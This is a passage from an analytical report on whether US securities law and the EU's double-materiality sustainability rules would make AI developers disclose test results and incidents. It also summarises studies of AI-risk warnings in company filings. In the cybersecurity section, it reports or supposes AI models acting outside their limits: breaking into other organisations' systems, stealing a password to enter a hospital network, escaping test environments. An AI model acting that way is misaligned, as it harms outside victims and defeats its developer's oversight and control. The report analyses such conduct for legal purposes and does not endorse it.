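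Alphabet answered that it had fixed the flaw before filing the reports. Ikuta thought the fix did not resolve the issue, because a flaw that had lasted three years suggested serious problems with Google's security controls, and the memo had described further vulnerabilities. An AI developer might offer the same defence after training an unwanted behaviour out of a model before release. The defence would be weak if the developer's staff did not know why the behaviour had appeared or whether other models shared it.

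The memo itself also counted as evidence of materiality, because Google's staff had predicted serious consequences. Developers write many internal assessments of their models, and some must contain similar predictions. But Google's staff had predicted consequences for Google, and a memo that predicted harm only to people outside the company would be less useful to shareholders trying to prove materiality.

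Claims based on ten other statements in the Rhode Island case failed. The Ninth Circuit assumes that investors know how to discount vague optimism, and looks instead for concrete descriptions of the past or present that are materially misleading. "We take safety seriously" would almost certainly be too vague to support a claim. "We test every model before release" is concrete and might mislead if the company had skipped a test. If the tests took place and went badly, the statement would still be true, and a court would have to decide whether it implied good results.

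Sherry (2022) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Alphabet's appeal in March 2022, although Alphabet argued that the appeals courts were split over whether risk factors must cover past events. Ikuta had declined to follow another appeals court's unpublished decision that a warning about future harm generally would not mislead investors about the present. Most large US developers are headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, but a shareholder who sues elsewhere might face a less sympathetic court.

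### The Facebook case

Cambridge Analytica's misconduct led to a similar suit against Facebook, now Meta. The company's 10-K for 2016 warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business". Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew about the misconduct when it filed the report. The district court dismissed the claims about these warnings because the press had already reported the misconduct. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), a Ninth Circuit panel followed the Alphabet ruling and held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that some of the risk statements were false. It said the district court's reasoning "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew" (The D&O Diary, 2023).

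Facebook appealed. The Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case in late 2024 as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have taken the case. The justices left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it.

The case went back to the district court, where the shareholders still had to show a strong inference of intent or recklessness. Facebook argued that it made no sense to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". In the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), Judge Edward Davila answered that the whole purpose of these filings is to inform the market. He allowed the claims about Cambridge Analytica's original misuse of the data to proceed, but not those about its later failure to delete the data. Investors asked him in August to let them sue as a class, according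 to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026), but nobody has yet proved fraud, nearly ten years after the 10-K.

Davila also considered whether investors had already learned the truth from newspaper stories. Most of the articles Facebook cited mentioned the data collection only in passing, and in some, Facebook or Cambridge Analytica denied any connection. He contrasted this with a company that publishes the information itself elsewhere. Developers that put unflattering results in their system cards can therefore argue that they hid nothing. A developer whose findings reach the public through a leak would have a harder time making that argument.

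How far these rulings apply to AI testing depends on how the company words its warnings. If a 10-K says "our models could act outside the limits we set" and the company's records show that one did so last month, the case looks much like Google+, at least if the episode was serious enough to be material. If the 10-K instead says "others could use our models to build weapons" and a test shows that a model would be helpful for this, the danger has grown, but the word "could" remains accurate because nobody has built anything. The Ninth Circuit's rule is easier to apply to what a model has done than to what it would enable someone else to do.

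### The four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K has the shortest deadline of the relevant rules, requiring companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material, but it must decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

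A May 2026 filing by CB Financial Services, a Pennsylvania bank holding company with a market value of about $174 million, shows how the rule can apply to AI. The company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed that its subsidiary, Community Bank, had learned on 5 May that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application. The exposed data included names, dates of birth and social security numbers. The company decided on 7 May that the incident was material and filed on 11 May, two business days later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this is believed to be the first such filing to result from "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, and the person responsible was probably an employee trying to work faster.

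In the filing, the company said it considered the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, even though its operations continued normally and it expected no material effect on its financial condition or results. So at least one listed company has treated a danger to outsiders, in this case its own customers, as important to investors without a significant loss on its books.

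A developer's lawyer might warn, with some justification, against relying much on the bank's filing. No court has reviewed the bank's judgement, and a small bank may file out of caution. The bank was also notifying affected customers under state and federal rules, so the news would have come out anyway. A developer with an alarming test result usually doesn't have to send such notices.

### When a model breaks into someone else's systems

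CB Financial's incident involved its own customers' data, but in the AI incidents that drew the most attention in 2026, developers' models got into other organisations' systems. Item 1.05 probably does not cover such intrusions.

Regulation S-K defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the reporting company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. A model that launches an attack from its developer's test environment arguably meets the first half of this definition. But the second half covers only danger to the developer's own systems and data, not damage to the victim. The SEC's looser 2018 guidance defined an incident by adverse consequences to "an information system", as Ikuta quoted it, without specifying whose.

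This reading has some odd results. If a model stole a password from its developer's internal network, the developer would have to consider filing an 8-K, since the theft put its own systems at risk. If the model then used the password to enter a hospital's network, the harm to the hospital would not strengthen the case for the developer to file under Item 1.05, though the hospital's owner might have to file if it were listed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents took public information from the SEC's website and posted it elsewhere, and that OpenAI found no evidence that they had gained unauthorised access to accounts or non-public data. Even if OpenAI had been listed, Item 1.05 would probably not have required it to report the incident.

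The definition could arguably be read more broadly. It covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a break-in at a supplier that holds the developer's data could qualify. A model's escape from a sealed test environment might also count as an incident on the developer's own systems, although the developer could reply that it set up the test itself and that nothing of its own was at risk. Neither the SEC nor a court appears to have settled these questions.

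Item 1.05 does not apply to a dangerous-capability finding, because there has been no unauthorised occurrence. Companies can voluntarily report other events under Item 8.01, but they seem to do so rarely for AI risk. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that they dealt almost entirely with commercial matters such as licensing and computing deals. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet accounted for 56 of them, or 0.7%. The review was preliminary and did not fully analyse the text of the filings.

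The council proposed a separate 8-K item for AI incidents. Companies would also consider whether to file when measures such as harmful outputs, or the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, change sharply. This would catch some findings that Item 1.05 misses. But filing would still depend on a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results, so harm to anyone else would count only indirectly.

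### Haugen's attempt to use investor protection

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, tried to use these rules to make findings about harm public. She had given the Wall Street Journal internal documents, including research that found Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. She also filed eight complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled the public and investors, according to BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors suing Meta.

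Commentators disagreed about her chances. Just Security suggested that the SEC might be a bigger threat to Facebook than Congress. A writer for Thomson Reuters read redacted copies of the complaints and remained sceptical, because damage to civil society is not in itself securities fraud. According to Axios' *New complaints unlikely to hobble Facebook* (2021), the SEC would have to prove that the statements were false or misleading, that the company knew it, and that the statements were material to investors' decisions.

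Two more complaints followed in February 2022. According to Gizmodo, one argued that some investors "simply will not want to invest" in a company that fails to deal with misinformation and then misstates what it is doing. This resembles the argument, discussed above, that a reasonable investor may care about more than returns. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case on any of the ten complaints, so the argument has not been properly tested.

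Shareholders got further when an Ohio public pension fund sued over much the same documents. Meta argued that the statements at issue were too general to amount to fraud. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety* reports that a federal judge agreed about some of them but let the suit continue because others described specific actions, such as removing content that breaks Meta's rules. Haugen's documents mattered to the case because they could contradict what the company had said. If Meta had never described its policies, the same research would have given shareholders much less to sue over.

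The largest sum came from claims about harm to users and deception of the public, which did not require the states to show that the risks mattered to investors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). They alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and had misrepresented the risks. The settlement does not establish that these claims were true.

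### How much of this reaches private developers

The ban on fraud covers private companies too, because Rule 10b-5 applies to the purchase or sale of "any security", whether or not it trades on an exchange. If OpenAI sold shares privately and knowingly misled the buyers by saying that its models had never left their test environments, those buyers could sue. But a private company that says nothing on the subject makes only a pure omission, and Items 105, 303 and 1.05 do not require it to disclose anything while it has no public filings to make.

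Jia points out that the leading AI developers financed their growth almost entirely through venture capital and private placements, without the public disclosure that registration requires. Large private investors can ask for test results before they invest, and a developer can share them under a confidentiality agreement, so investors may be well informed while the public learns nothing. A listed company has less freedom to do this, since the SEC's Regulation FD generally prevents it from giving material information to selected investors without also publishing it.

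A private developer's findings could also matter to a listed company that has invested in it. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, but it would judge whether a finding was material to Microsoft itself, and few would be. OpenAI's confidential draft registration has not made it liable under Section 11, which applies only once a registration statement takes effect. Until then, unless another law requires disclosure, OpenAI can decide which test results to publish, as long as what it tells investors is not misleading.

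## Double materiality under the EU sustainability reporting rules

Staying private would not by itself exempt OpenAI from the EU's sustainability reporting rules, which depend mostly on a company's size and where it does business. Under the rules, harm to outsiders is also material in itself.

### From climate guidelines to a binding test

The European Commission introduced the phrase "double materiality" in June 2019, in non-binding guidelines on climate reporting. A 2014 directive already required large listed companies, banks and insurers to publish the information needed to understand their development, performance and position, and the impact of their activity. The Commission observed that a company's development, performance and position mostly interest investors, while its impact mostly interests citizens, consumers, employees and local communities. A steelmaker's emissions could therefore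 be worth reporting either because a carbon tax might make them expensive or because they warm the climate.

The CSRD made this a binding test in 2022 and extended it to many more companies. The details are in the ESRS, which the Commission adopted in July 2023 and revised in July 2026. EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026) contains the current text of ESRS 1, the standard that sets out the test. EFRAG is a non-profit that advises the Commission on reporting standards.

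### Either perspective is enough

A topic passes the impact test if it relates to the company's material effects, good or bad, on people or the environment. These effects can arise from the company's own operations, its products and services, or its business relationships anywhere in its value chain, which includes suppliers, distributors and customers. The relationships can be indirect, with no contract between the company and the other business. If a manufacturer uses cobalt that children mined, ESRS 1 connects the harm to the manufacturer even though a smelter and a trader stand between the manufacturer and the mine.

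A topic passes the financial test if it triggers, or could reasonably be expected to trigger, material effects on the company's cash flows, financial position or performance, development, access to finance, or cost of capital. For both tests, the short term is normally the financial year, the medium term runs up to five years after that, and the long term is anything later.

A matter is material if it meets either test, and ESRS 1 states that an impact can be material "exclusively from an impact perspective". An impact that at first affects only outsiders can later become a financial problem for the company, for example when a government begins to fine companies for it.

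Once a topic qualifies, a further test determines which facts about it go into the report. A fact is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. These readers include investors and lenders deciding whether to provide money, as well as business partners, trade unions and civil society groups making decisions about the company's impacts. "Could reasonably be expected to influence" sounds weaker than the "would" in *TSC*, but the practical difference may be small, and the two tests differ more in whose decisions count.

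### Assessing a dye works

Suppose a textile company with 3,000 employees and a turnover of €600 million dyes cloth at a riverside factory. It first has to understand its activities, its business relationships and the people they affect. It then lists its actual and potential impacts. It has to concentrate on the areas where material impacts are likely to arise, but it doesn't have to search exhaustively.

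Next the company assesses how severe each negative impact is. Under ESRS 1, severity depends on scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how widespread it is) and irremediable character (how hard it is to remedy). ESRS 1 does not require numerical scores, but they make the reasoning easier to follow, so here the company scores each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the highest score as the severity.

| Impact | Scale | Scope | Hard to remedy | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
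|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye in the wastewater has thinned the fish for 4 km downstream (actual) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| A storage tank bursts and poisons the drinking water of 40,000 people (potential) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A new drying line smells in hot weather (potential) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Children pick the cotton on a supplier's farms (potential) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

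Taking the highest mark follows from the rule that any one of the three factors can make an impact severe. Averaging the marks would work against that rule. For example, a grave injury to a handful of people who later recovered completely might get marks of 5, 1 and 1. The average is 2.3, so a company with a threshold of 3 would leave the injury out of its report.

The fish have already gone, so the company judges that impact on severity alone. For the other three impacts, it has to combine severity with likelihood. Multiplying them resembles the weighing of probability and magnitude in *Basic*, but if the company reports every impact that scores 8 or more, it will report the smell and leave out the poisoned water.

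ESRS 1 addresses this problem only for human rights, where the severity of a potential impact takes precedence over its likelihood. Its list of topics includes water and sanitation among the rights of affected communities, so the burst tank should qualify. The standard gives no formula for "precedence". The most natural reading is that a low probability cannot by itself keep a severe human rights impact out of the report, though it may still affect how soon the company acts on it. Presumably some probabilities, such as one in a billion, are too low to require disclosure, and each company has to decide where to set the threshold.

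The rule that severity takes precedence applies only to impacts a company has already identified, and the company is allowed to look mainly where material impacts are likely to arise. The rule would therefore also miss an improbable disaster in a part of the business that nobody examined.

Unlike a shareholder's loss under *Basic*, scope keeps rising with the number of people harmed. (On a scale of 1 to 5 it stops at 5, of course, which is a weakness of the scale and not of the standard.)

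### Safeguards, repairs and the threshold

The company might argue that these scores are too high given its safeguards. Under ESRS 1, it can count a safeguard against a potential impact only if the safeguard is already in place and the company can reasonably assume it works. A second wall around the tank would lower the likelihood if it is already built and the company can reasonably expect it to hold, but a plan to build one next spring would not.

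For harm that has already happened, the company has to separate mitigation from remediation. In ESRS 1's example of an oil spill, containing the spill is mitigation and reduces the severity. Repairing the damage afterwards is remediation, which the company must ignore when assessing severity if it did the repairs in the same year. So the dye works cannot lower the severity in the first row by restocking the river in October. It also cannot present the restocking as a positive impact offsetting the harm, because cleaning up one's own damage does not count as a positive impact. Obeying the law does not count as one either, and a discharge within the factory's permit can still be material.

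The company then needs a threshold. The standard calls for "appropriate qualitative considerations and quantitative thresholds" but gives no number, not even a starting point like the 5% that accountants use. In this example the company would probably report the fish, the tank and the cotton, but whether it reports the smell depends on the threshold it sets.

Alongside this, the company assesses financial risks, including those that arise from its impacts, such as a lawsuit by the town, and those unrelated to any harm it causes. For example, the factory needs river water, so a drought could stop production. The company assesses each risk by its likelihood and the possible size of its financial effect. If it expects no fine, lawsuit or lost customers over the fish, that impact fails the financial test, but the company still has to report it.

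The report goes into the annual management report. For each material topic, the company describes who is responsible for it, how it affects the company's strategy, what the company is doing about it, and any metrics and targets. Under a broad heading, the company reports only on the material part, so in the fish example it would report on water pollution but not on microplastics. At each reporting date, it has to consider whether anything significant has changed since the last assessment.

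### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU cut back the regime in two steps. The first was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called Omnibus I, which limits the ordinary reporting duty to companies and groups with both a net turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees on average. The CSRD had been due to cover all large companies and most smaller listed ones. Omnibus I took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law. The narrower scope applies to financial years from 2027, and until then member states may exempt companies that will fall out of scope.

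The second step was the revision of the ESRS, which the Commission adopted on 3 July. Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council had until 4 September to object and neither did. The revision appeared in the Official Journal on 21 September as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1563, according to Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/1563* (2026). It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. For 2026, companies that already report may use the revised standards, the old standards, or the old standards with some of the new reliefs.

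Double materiality survived, but the way companies carry out the assessment changed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) contains an explanatory memorandum that sets out the main points:

- A company may now work from the top down. If its sector, locations and business model make it evident that a topic is or isn't material, it can stop there without assessing each impact separately.
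- A company "shall not" report information that is immaterial, apart from some clearly labelled extras. EFRAG's draft had only freed companies from having to report it.
- A company may omit some information even if it is material. This includes trade secrets, classified information, and details that would endanger a person's or an organisation's security.

The top-down approach suits a bank deciding whether microplastics are a material topic. It works less well for a company with an unfamiliar kind of risk, because what seems evident from a business model depends on what people already know about such businesses. Without its test results, a developer that sells a chatbot by subscription looks like any other software company. ESRS 1 does require a closer assessment where the answer is not evident or where a closer assessment could reasonably be expected to change it, so a developer that already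 has alarming results should not be able to judge materiality by its sector alone.

The exemption for trade secrets may matter more for AI. A company that omits information because publishing it would seriously prejudice its commercial position must meet several conditions, including that readers can still get a fair and balanced understanding of its risks and impacts. That condition does not apply to trade secrets. The company only has to disclose, for each item it omits, that it has used the exemption, and reconsider the omission every year, although a more general provision requires it to make every effort to keep the rest of the disclosure relevant. A developer could probably argue that detailed results from its own tests are trade secrets, in which case readers would know that it had omitted information but not what the information was.

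The exception for security is easier to defend. An account of how a model helped testers with a chemical weapon could help someone build one, so a materiality test should not force its publication.

### Whether US developers have to report

A European subsidiary of a US developer must report under the ordinary duty if it exceeds both thresholds on its own. Google, Meta and Microsoft have long had large subsidiaries in Ireland, and some of these may well qualify. Anthropic's and OpenAI's European offices are much newer and probably have too few employees. A subsidiary reports for itself, not for its American parent. But the impacts of its products count, so harm done with a model it sells might belong in its report even though the parent trained the model.

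A separate rule, Article 40a of the EU's Accounting Directive, covers groups whose parent company is outside the EU. After the 2026 changes, it applies if the group's EU turnover exceeded €450 million in each of the last two financial years and the group has an EU subsidiary with turnover above €200 million or, if it has no such subsidiary, a branch of that size. The rule has no minimum number of employees, so specialised AI developers are more likely to fall under it. At the pace of its first half of 2026, Anthropic would reach €450 million in EU turnover even if less than 2% of its revenue came from the EU. It is harder to tell whether a European subsidiary or branch records enough of those sales.

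Article 40a can apply to unlisted companies, so OpenAI could have to report while it is still private. The threshold applies to the whole group, so SpaceX's satellite internet business would count towards it along with its Grok models. A developer that sold to Europeans directly from the United States, with no subsidiary or branch in the EU, would not have to report under Article 40a. The Commission has until April 2031 to report on whether the law should cover such companies.

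Article 40a takes its list of required contents from the one for EU groups but leaves out the items on the company's own risks and opportunities. Non-EU groups will therefore report essentially only on their impacts. Anthropic would apply an investor's test in its SEC filings and an impact test in its EU report, and would never have to carry out the full double assessment for the group. For now, OpenAI would apply only the impact test.

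According to the law firm timeline in Mondaq's *Omnibus I update*, draft standards for non-EU groups are expected in 2027 and the first financial year those groups must report on is 2028, so the first reports should come out in 2029. Enforcement has a weakness because the duty to publish falls on the subsidiary or branch. If the parent does not hand over the information, the subsidiary publishes what it has, along with a statement that the parent withheld the rest. That statement would embarrass a developer, but perhaps less than some of the information it might be withholding.

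### Which topics could hold AI risk

The ESRS have ten topical standards, on subjects such as climate change, pollution, the company's workforce and business conduct, but none on AI. A developer's electricity use would go under climate change and its treatment of whistleblowers under business conduct. The dangers of its models could fit under two of the social standards or in a category the company defines itself.

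ESRS S4, the standard on consumers and end-users, is the best fit for harm to people who use a product. Its sub-topics include privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and personal safety, which includes health and the protection of children. The harm to young people that the states alleged against Meta would fit there easily, as would harm from a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice.

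If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the victims are patients who may never have used the model. These patients may not fit well under ESRS S3, the standard on affected communities. Its sub-topics cover matters such as land, housing, water, freedom of assembly and the rights of indigenous peoples, and seem designed more for mines and plantations than for software. The patients are also a community only in the loose sense that the same attack harmed them.

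The list of topics is not exhaustive, though. If a company concludes that the standards do not cover a material impact, or do not cover it in enough detail, it must write its own disclosure, which the ESRS call "entity-specific". A developer therefore could not leave out a severe impact on the grounds that no listed topic covered it. The most serious AI risks probably belong in these entity-specific disclosures.

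A company that writes its own disclosure has to choose its own metrics, which must be relevant, rest on reasonable and verifiable information, and come with enough context to be understood. The company must also consider whether readers can compare the metrics over time and with those of others in the same sector. This is manageable for pollution because chemists agree on how to measure chromium in a river. AI developers do not yet agree in the same way on how to measure a model's tendency to deceive its users, so the figures for one developer's models may not be comparable with another's.

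Standards for particular industries might have helped, but Omnibus I removed the Commission's mandate to write them, to avoid adding to the number of items companies must report. The Commission can still issue guidance on what is likely to be material in a given sector, and developers can draw on good practice elsewhere. They could not simply refer readers to a system card, because ESRS 1 lets a company incorporate information by reference only from a short list of official documents, such as its financial statements, and only if the information has had the same level of outside checking as the sustainability statement.

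Companies that already report and are above the two size thresholds may leave out S3 and S4 for financial years before 2027.

### The ISSB standards

Many countries outside the EU base their rules on the work of the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for the accounting rules used in most of the world, set up the ISSB in 2021. In 2023 the ISSB issued a general standard, IFRS S1, and a climate standard, IFRS S2. Both use financial materiality alone, so a company reports the sustainability risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders.

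The ISSB test is worded almost the same as the financial half of the EU test, because the EU has tried to keep the two systems compatible, but it has no impact half. Under the ISSB standards, the dye works would report the drought and might report the tank, because a poisoned town would sue. It would report the harm to the fish only if that was likely to cost it money.

The ISSB's approach has the advantage that a report written only for investors can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the company's prospects. A report that also serves unions and environmental groups has no such simple rule. Supporters also say that companies can publish a separate report on their impacts for everyone else, for which the Global Reporting Initiative has long offered voluntary standards. But companies have less reason to publish such a report voluntarily when they have more harm to disclose.

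Even on the financial side, a company that follows the revised ESRS does not automatically comply with IFRS S1 and S2, according to *EC Delegated Regulation on Revised ESRS*, a comparison by the Belgian institute of auditors (IBR-IRE).

### The company assesses itself

The most obvious objection to the EU test is that a company with something to hide also decides what is worth reporting. The law firm Arendt, in *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026), describes the materiality assessment as a gatekeeper, but the company carries out that assessment itself. The dye works chose its own scores, method of combining them and threshold. With a slightly higher threshold, it could have left the fish out of the report without stating a falsehood.

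The usual reply is that an outside auditor has to give an opinion on the report, including on how the company decided what to put in it. The company must also disclose the judgements that most affect what it reports, and the results of its dealings with the people it affects are supposed to be a key input to those decisions. The directors are collectively responsible for the report.

The auditor gives only "limited assurance", which roughly means that nothing came to its attention to suggest the report was wrong. The Commission could originally have moved to the stricter "reasonable assurance" that applies to financial accounts, but Omnibus I removed that option to save companies money. It also moved the deadline for a common EU standard on limited assurance from October 2026 to July 2027. The materiality rules were clarified partly out of worry that auditors were pushing companies to report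 too much. Gregor (2026), in *Europe just simplified sustainability reporting*, argues that the debate about how much companies report has missed the more important question of whether readers can trust the reports, and that the revision undermines that trust.

Companies decide for themselves what is material in the US as well as the EU, and the US test works mostly through companies' fear of being sued later. Self-assessment has no obvious alternative, since no outsider knows a company's business well enough to list its impacts from scratch. But relying on it is probably a bigger problem for AI than for factories. Outsiders can count the fish in a river or test its water without a factory's permission. They can similarly probe a released AI model, but usually not an unreleased one, and they cannot see the developer's internal tests of either. An auditor can check that the developer had a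 process for sorting the test results, but may not have the expertise to tell whether it sorted them correctly.

### Length and cost

Companies have complained that the reports take a lot of work and that few people read them. A 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness called the EU's sustainability reporting framework "a major source of regulatory burden", and the recitals to Omnibus I quote it with approval. The complaint about length resembles Justice Marshall's warning about an avalanche of trivial information, and it is stronger against a test with several audiences, because each has its own idea of what is important.

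The revision was partly a response to this. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), it cuts mandatory datapoints, the individual items a company may have to report, by over 60% and is expected to reduce each company's reporting costs by over 30%. EFRAG estimated that its own draft, which differs somewhat from the final text, would save companies in scope €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or €4.7 billion including the companies that supply them with data. The larger figure is about 44% of the baseline, which implies that the old rules would have cost nearly €11 billion over those five years.

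EFRAG also assessed what readers would lose, but mainly qualitatively, because the value of a report to a trade union or an investor is hard to put into euros. It concluded that the revision would not significantly affect the benefits for readers. This may be right, but a figure for the savings alone cannot show whether the cuts were worth making. For a company with one severe and unusual impact, whether it reports that impact matters much more than the number of datapoints.

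The ban on immaterial information stops a company from hiding a serious finding among many trivial ones, but it also gives the company a respectable reason to omit a borderline finding that it might previously have included to be safe. The company could still publish that finding elsewhere, but it would not have to be audited there.

### Legal exposure

Lawyers have good reason to worry that a company's opponents could quote its official report in court if it says "our product could cause severe harm." A listed developer might describe a serious potential impact in its EU report but only a vague possibility in its 10-K. Its shareholders could then use the EU report to show what the company knew when it wrote the 10-K, much as Google's internal memo counted against Alphabet. On this view, companies will probably write cautious boilerplate that helps nobody.

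The revised rules give companies some protection. Companies can use the omissions described above, and the Commission has clarified that updating an estimate of future financial effects does not in itself count as an "error". Reporting a potential impact is also not an admission of fault. A company that stores toxic chemicals beside a river, for example, would only be stating that a spill could happen.

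Publication can also help the company in court. By Judge Davila's reasoning in the Facebook case, a developer that had described the danger in its EU report could answer a shareholder suit by saying it had hidden nothing. That defense would be less useful against victims of an attack, who could argue that the developer had foreseen the danger and sold the model anyway. The legal risk is real, but much of it comes from knowing about the danger, and a developer whose test results came out in litigation would face it too.

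## What company filings and sustainability reports have said about AI risk

Researchers have begun to compare what companies write about AI risk with what AI systems have done. Most of this work uses American filings, because anyone can download them and several organisations keep public lists of harm involving AI. There is less evidence from Europe. The first reports under the CSRD cover the 2024 financial year, and most come from manufacturers, banks and other companies that do not develop advanced AI.

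### The spread of AI warnings

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies and found that the share of companies mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share among the large companies in the S&P 500 rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

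The Conference Board also sorted the warnings by subject. According to Fortune (2025), the most common was reputation, which 38% of the companies mentioned. This category included disappointing AI projects, privacy breaches, bias, and hallucinations, which are false model outputs presented as fact. One in five companies mentioned cybersecurity, and 41 companies mentioned uncertain regulation. The count treats bias and hallucinations as risks to the company's reputation, though they can also harm customers.

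Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the warnings were generic. A warning that a company's use of AI may expose it to legal claims, for example, would be equally true of a bank and a supermarket. The SEC seems to have noticed the same thing, because it called for AI risk disclosures more specific to each company in its 2024 review of company disclosures. It has since declined to write rules about AI and relies on materiality instead.

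*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that companies' warnings about cybersecurity breaches were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began including the warnings regardless of their exposure. AI warnings may be becoming less informative in the same way, since a warning that almost every company gives does little to help investors tell companies apart. Generic warnings may still have some value, though, because another study the paper cites found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk.

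### Four incidents out of 307

A stricter check is to see what a company reports after something has gone wrong. Chincholikar and Chawla, two independent researchers, did this in *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026), using the AI Incident Database, a public record that draws on press reports. Their paper appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed journal.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 and tried to identify the company that had built or operated each system. They attributed subsidiaries' incidents to the parent company, so an incident involving a Waymo robotaxi counts as Alphabet's. They excluded 398 incidents because the record named no particular organisation, 400 because they could not confidently match the organisation to a company, 243 because the company was private, and a few dozen more because the company was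 foreign or delisted. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half of the incidents.

For each incident, they searched the 8-Ks, 10-Ks and quarterly reports that the company filed over the next twelve months. They looked for the event itself, the technology and the type of harm. They also read the risk factors and legal proceedings in the next 10-K, even if the search had found no clear match. They then graded each incident by the most specific passage they had found:

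| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

To qualify for the third row, a passage only had to name either the kind of technology or the kind of harm. If a chatbot had given a teenager dangerous advice, for example, a warning that chatbots may infringe copyright would have counted. Only 84 of the 278 warnings matched both the technology and the harm, so in about 70% of the incidents the filings contained at most a loosely related warning.

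Most of the seven incidents in the top two rows had cost the company money or involved it in legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, took charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in connection with restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. Other incidents came to light through lawsuits and investigations involving Meta, Tesla and General Motors. Both sums measure what a failed business cost its owner, as we would expect under a test based on investors' interests.

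The sample also included 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content and 57 errors by generative AI. None of these 127 cases were in the top two rows. They are probably the cases in the sample most similar to the everyday failures of a frontier developer's models.

Severity is central to impact materiality, but the study's seven disclosures are too few to establish whether companies are more likely to report graver harm. Companies disclosed two of the 42 incidents that the two researchers rated as severe (4.8%) and four of the 215 with limited harm (1.9%). The rate for severe incidents would have had to reach about 13% for the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference.

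### How far to trust the 307

The main result hardly changes if the search runs for 24 months instead of 12. Without the five companies that had the most incidents, only 53 incidents remain, but 92.5% of them still have no specific disclosure.

The counts in the top rows are less certain. A second grader who reviewed a sample of the incidents disagreed about all three in the second row, so the researchers give a range of five to seven disclosures in total. They also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents where they had found nothing specific, to check for missed disclosures. They found none, which suggests a true miss rate below about 7%. But 7% of the remaining 300 incidents would be about 21, three times the seven they found. The share of incidents with some specific disclosure could be as high as about 9%, which is still low.

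Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their results do not show that any company broke the law. Many of the incidents must have been far too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet. A company might also have discussed an incident on an earnings call or its website, neither of which they searched.

The sample is also limited to incidents that had already reached the press. In the terms of *TSC*, these events were part of the total mix, so a company that left one out of its 10-K was often leaving out something investors could already know. The study is therefore a poor guide to how companies treat findings that nobody outside knows about, such as internal test results. Incident databases would not normally include a test result if nobody was harmed.

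### Which harms companies warn about

Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned about the kind of harm that later occurred. They drew 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three incident databases and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed an annual report beforehand and an annual or quarterly report afterwards. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and counted an incident as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned the same type or if the company reported the incident itself in an 8-K.

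In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's 10-Ks from before and after the incident both mentioned that type of risk, so the incident counts as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income. Neither 10-K mentioned that type of risk, so the incident counts as missed.

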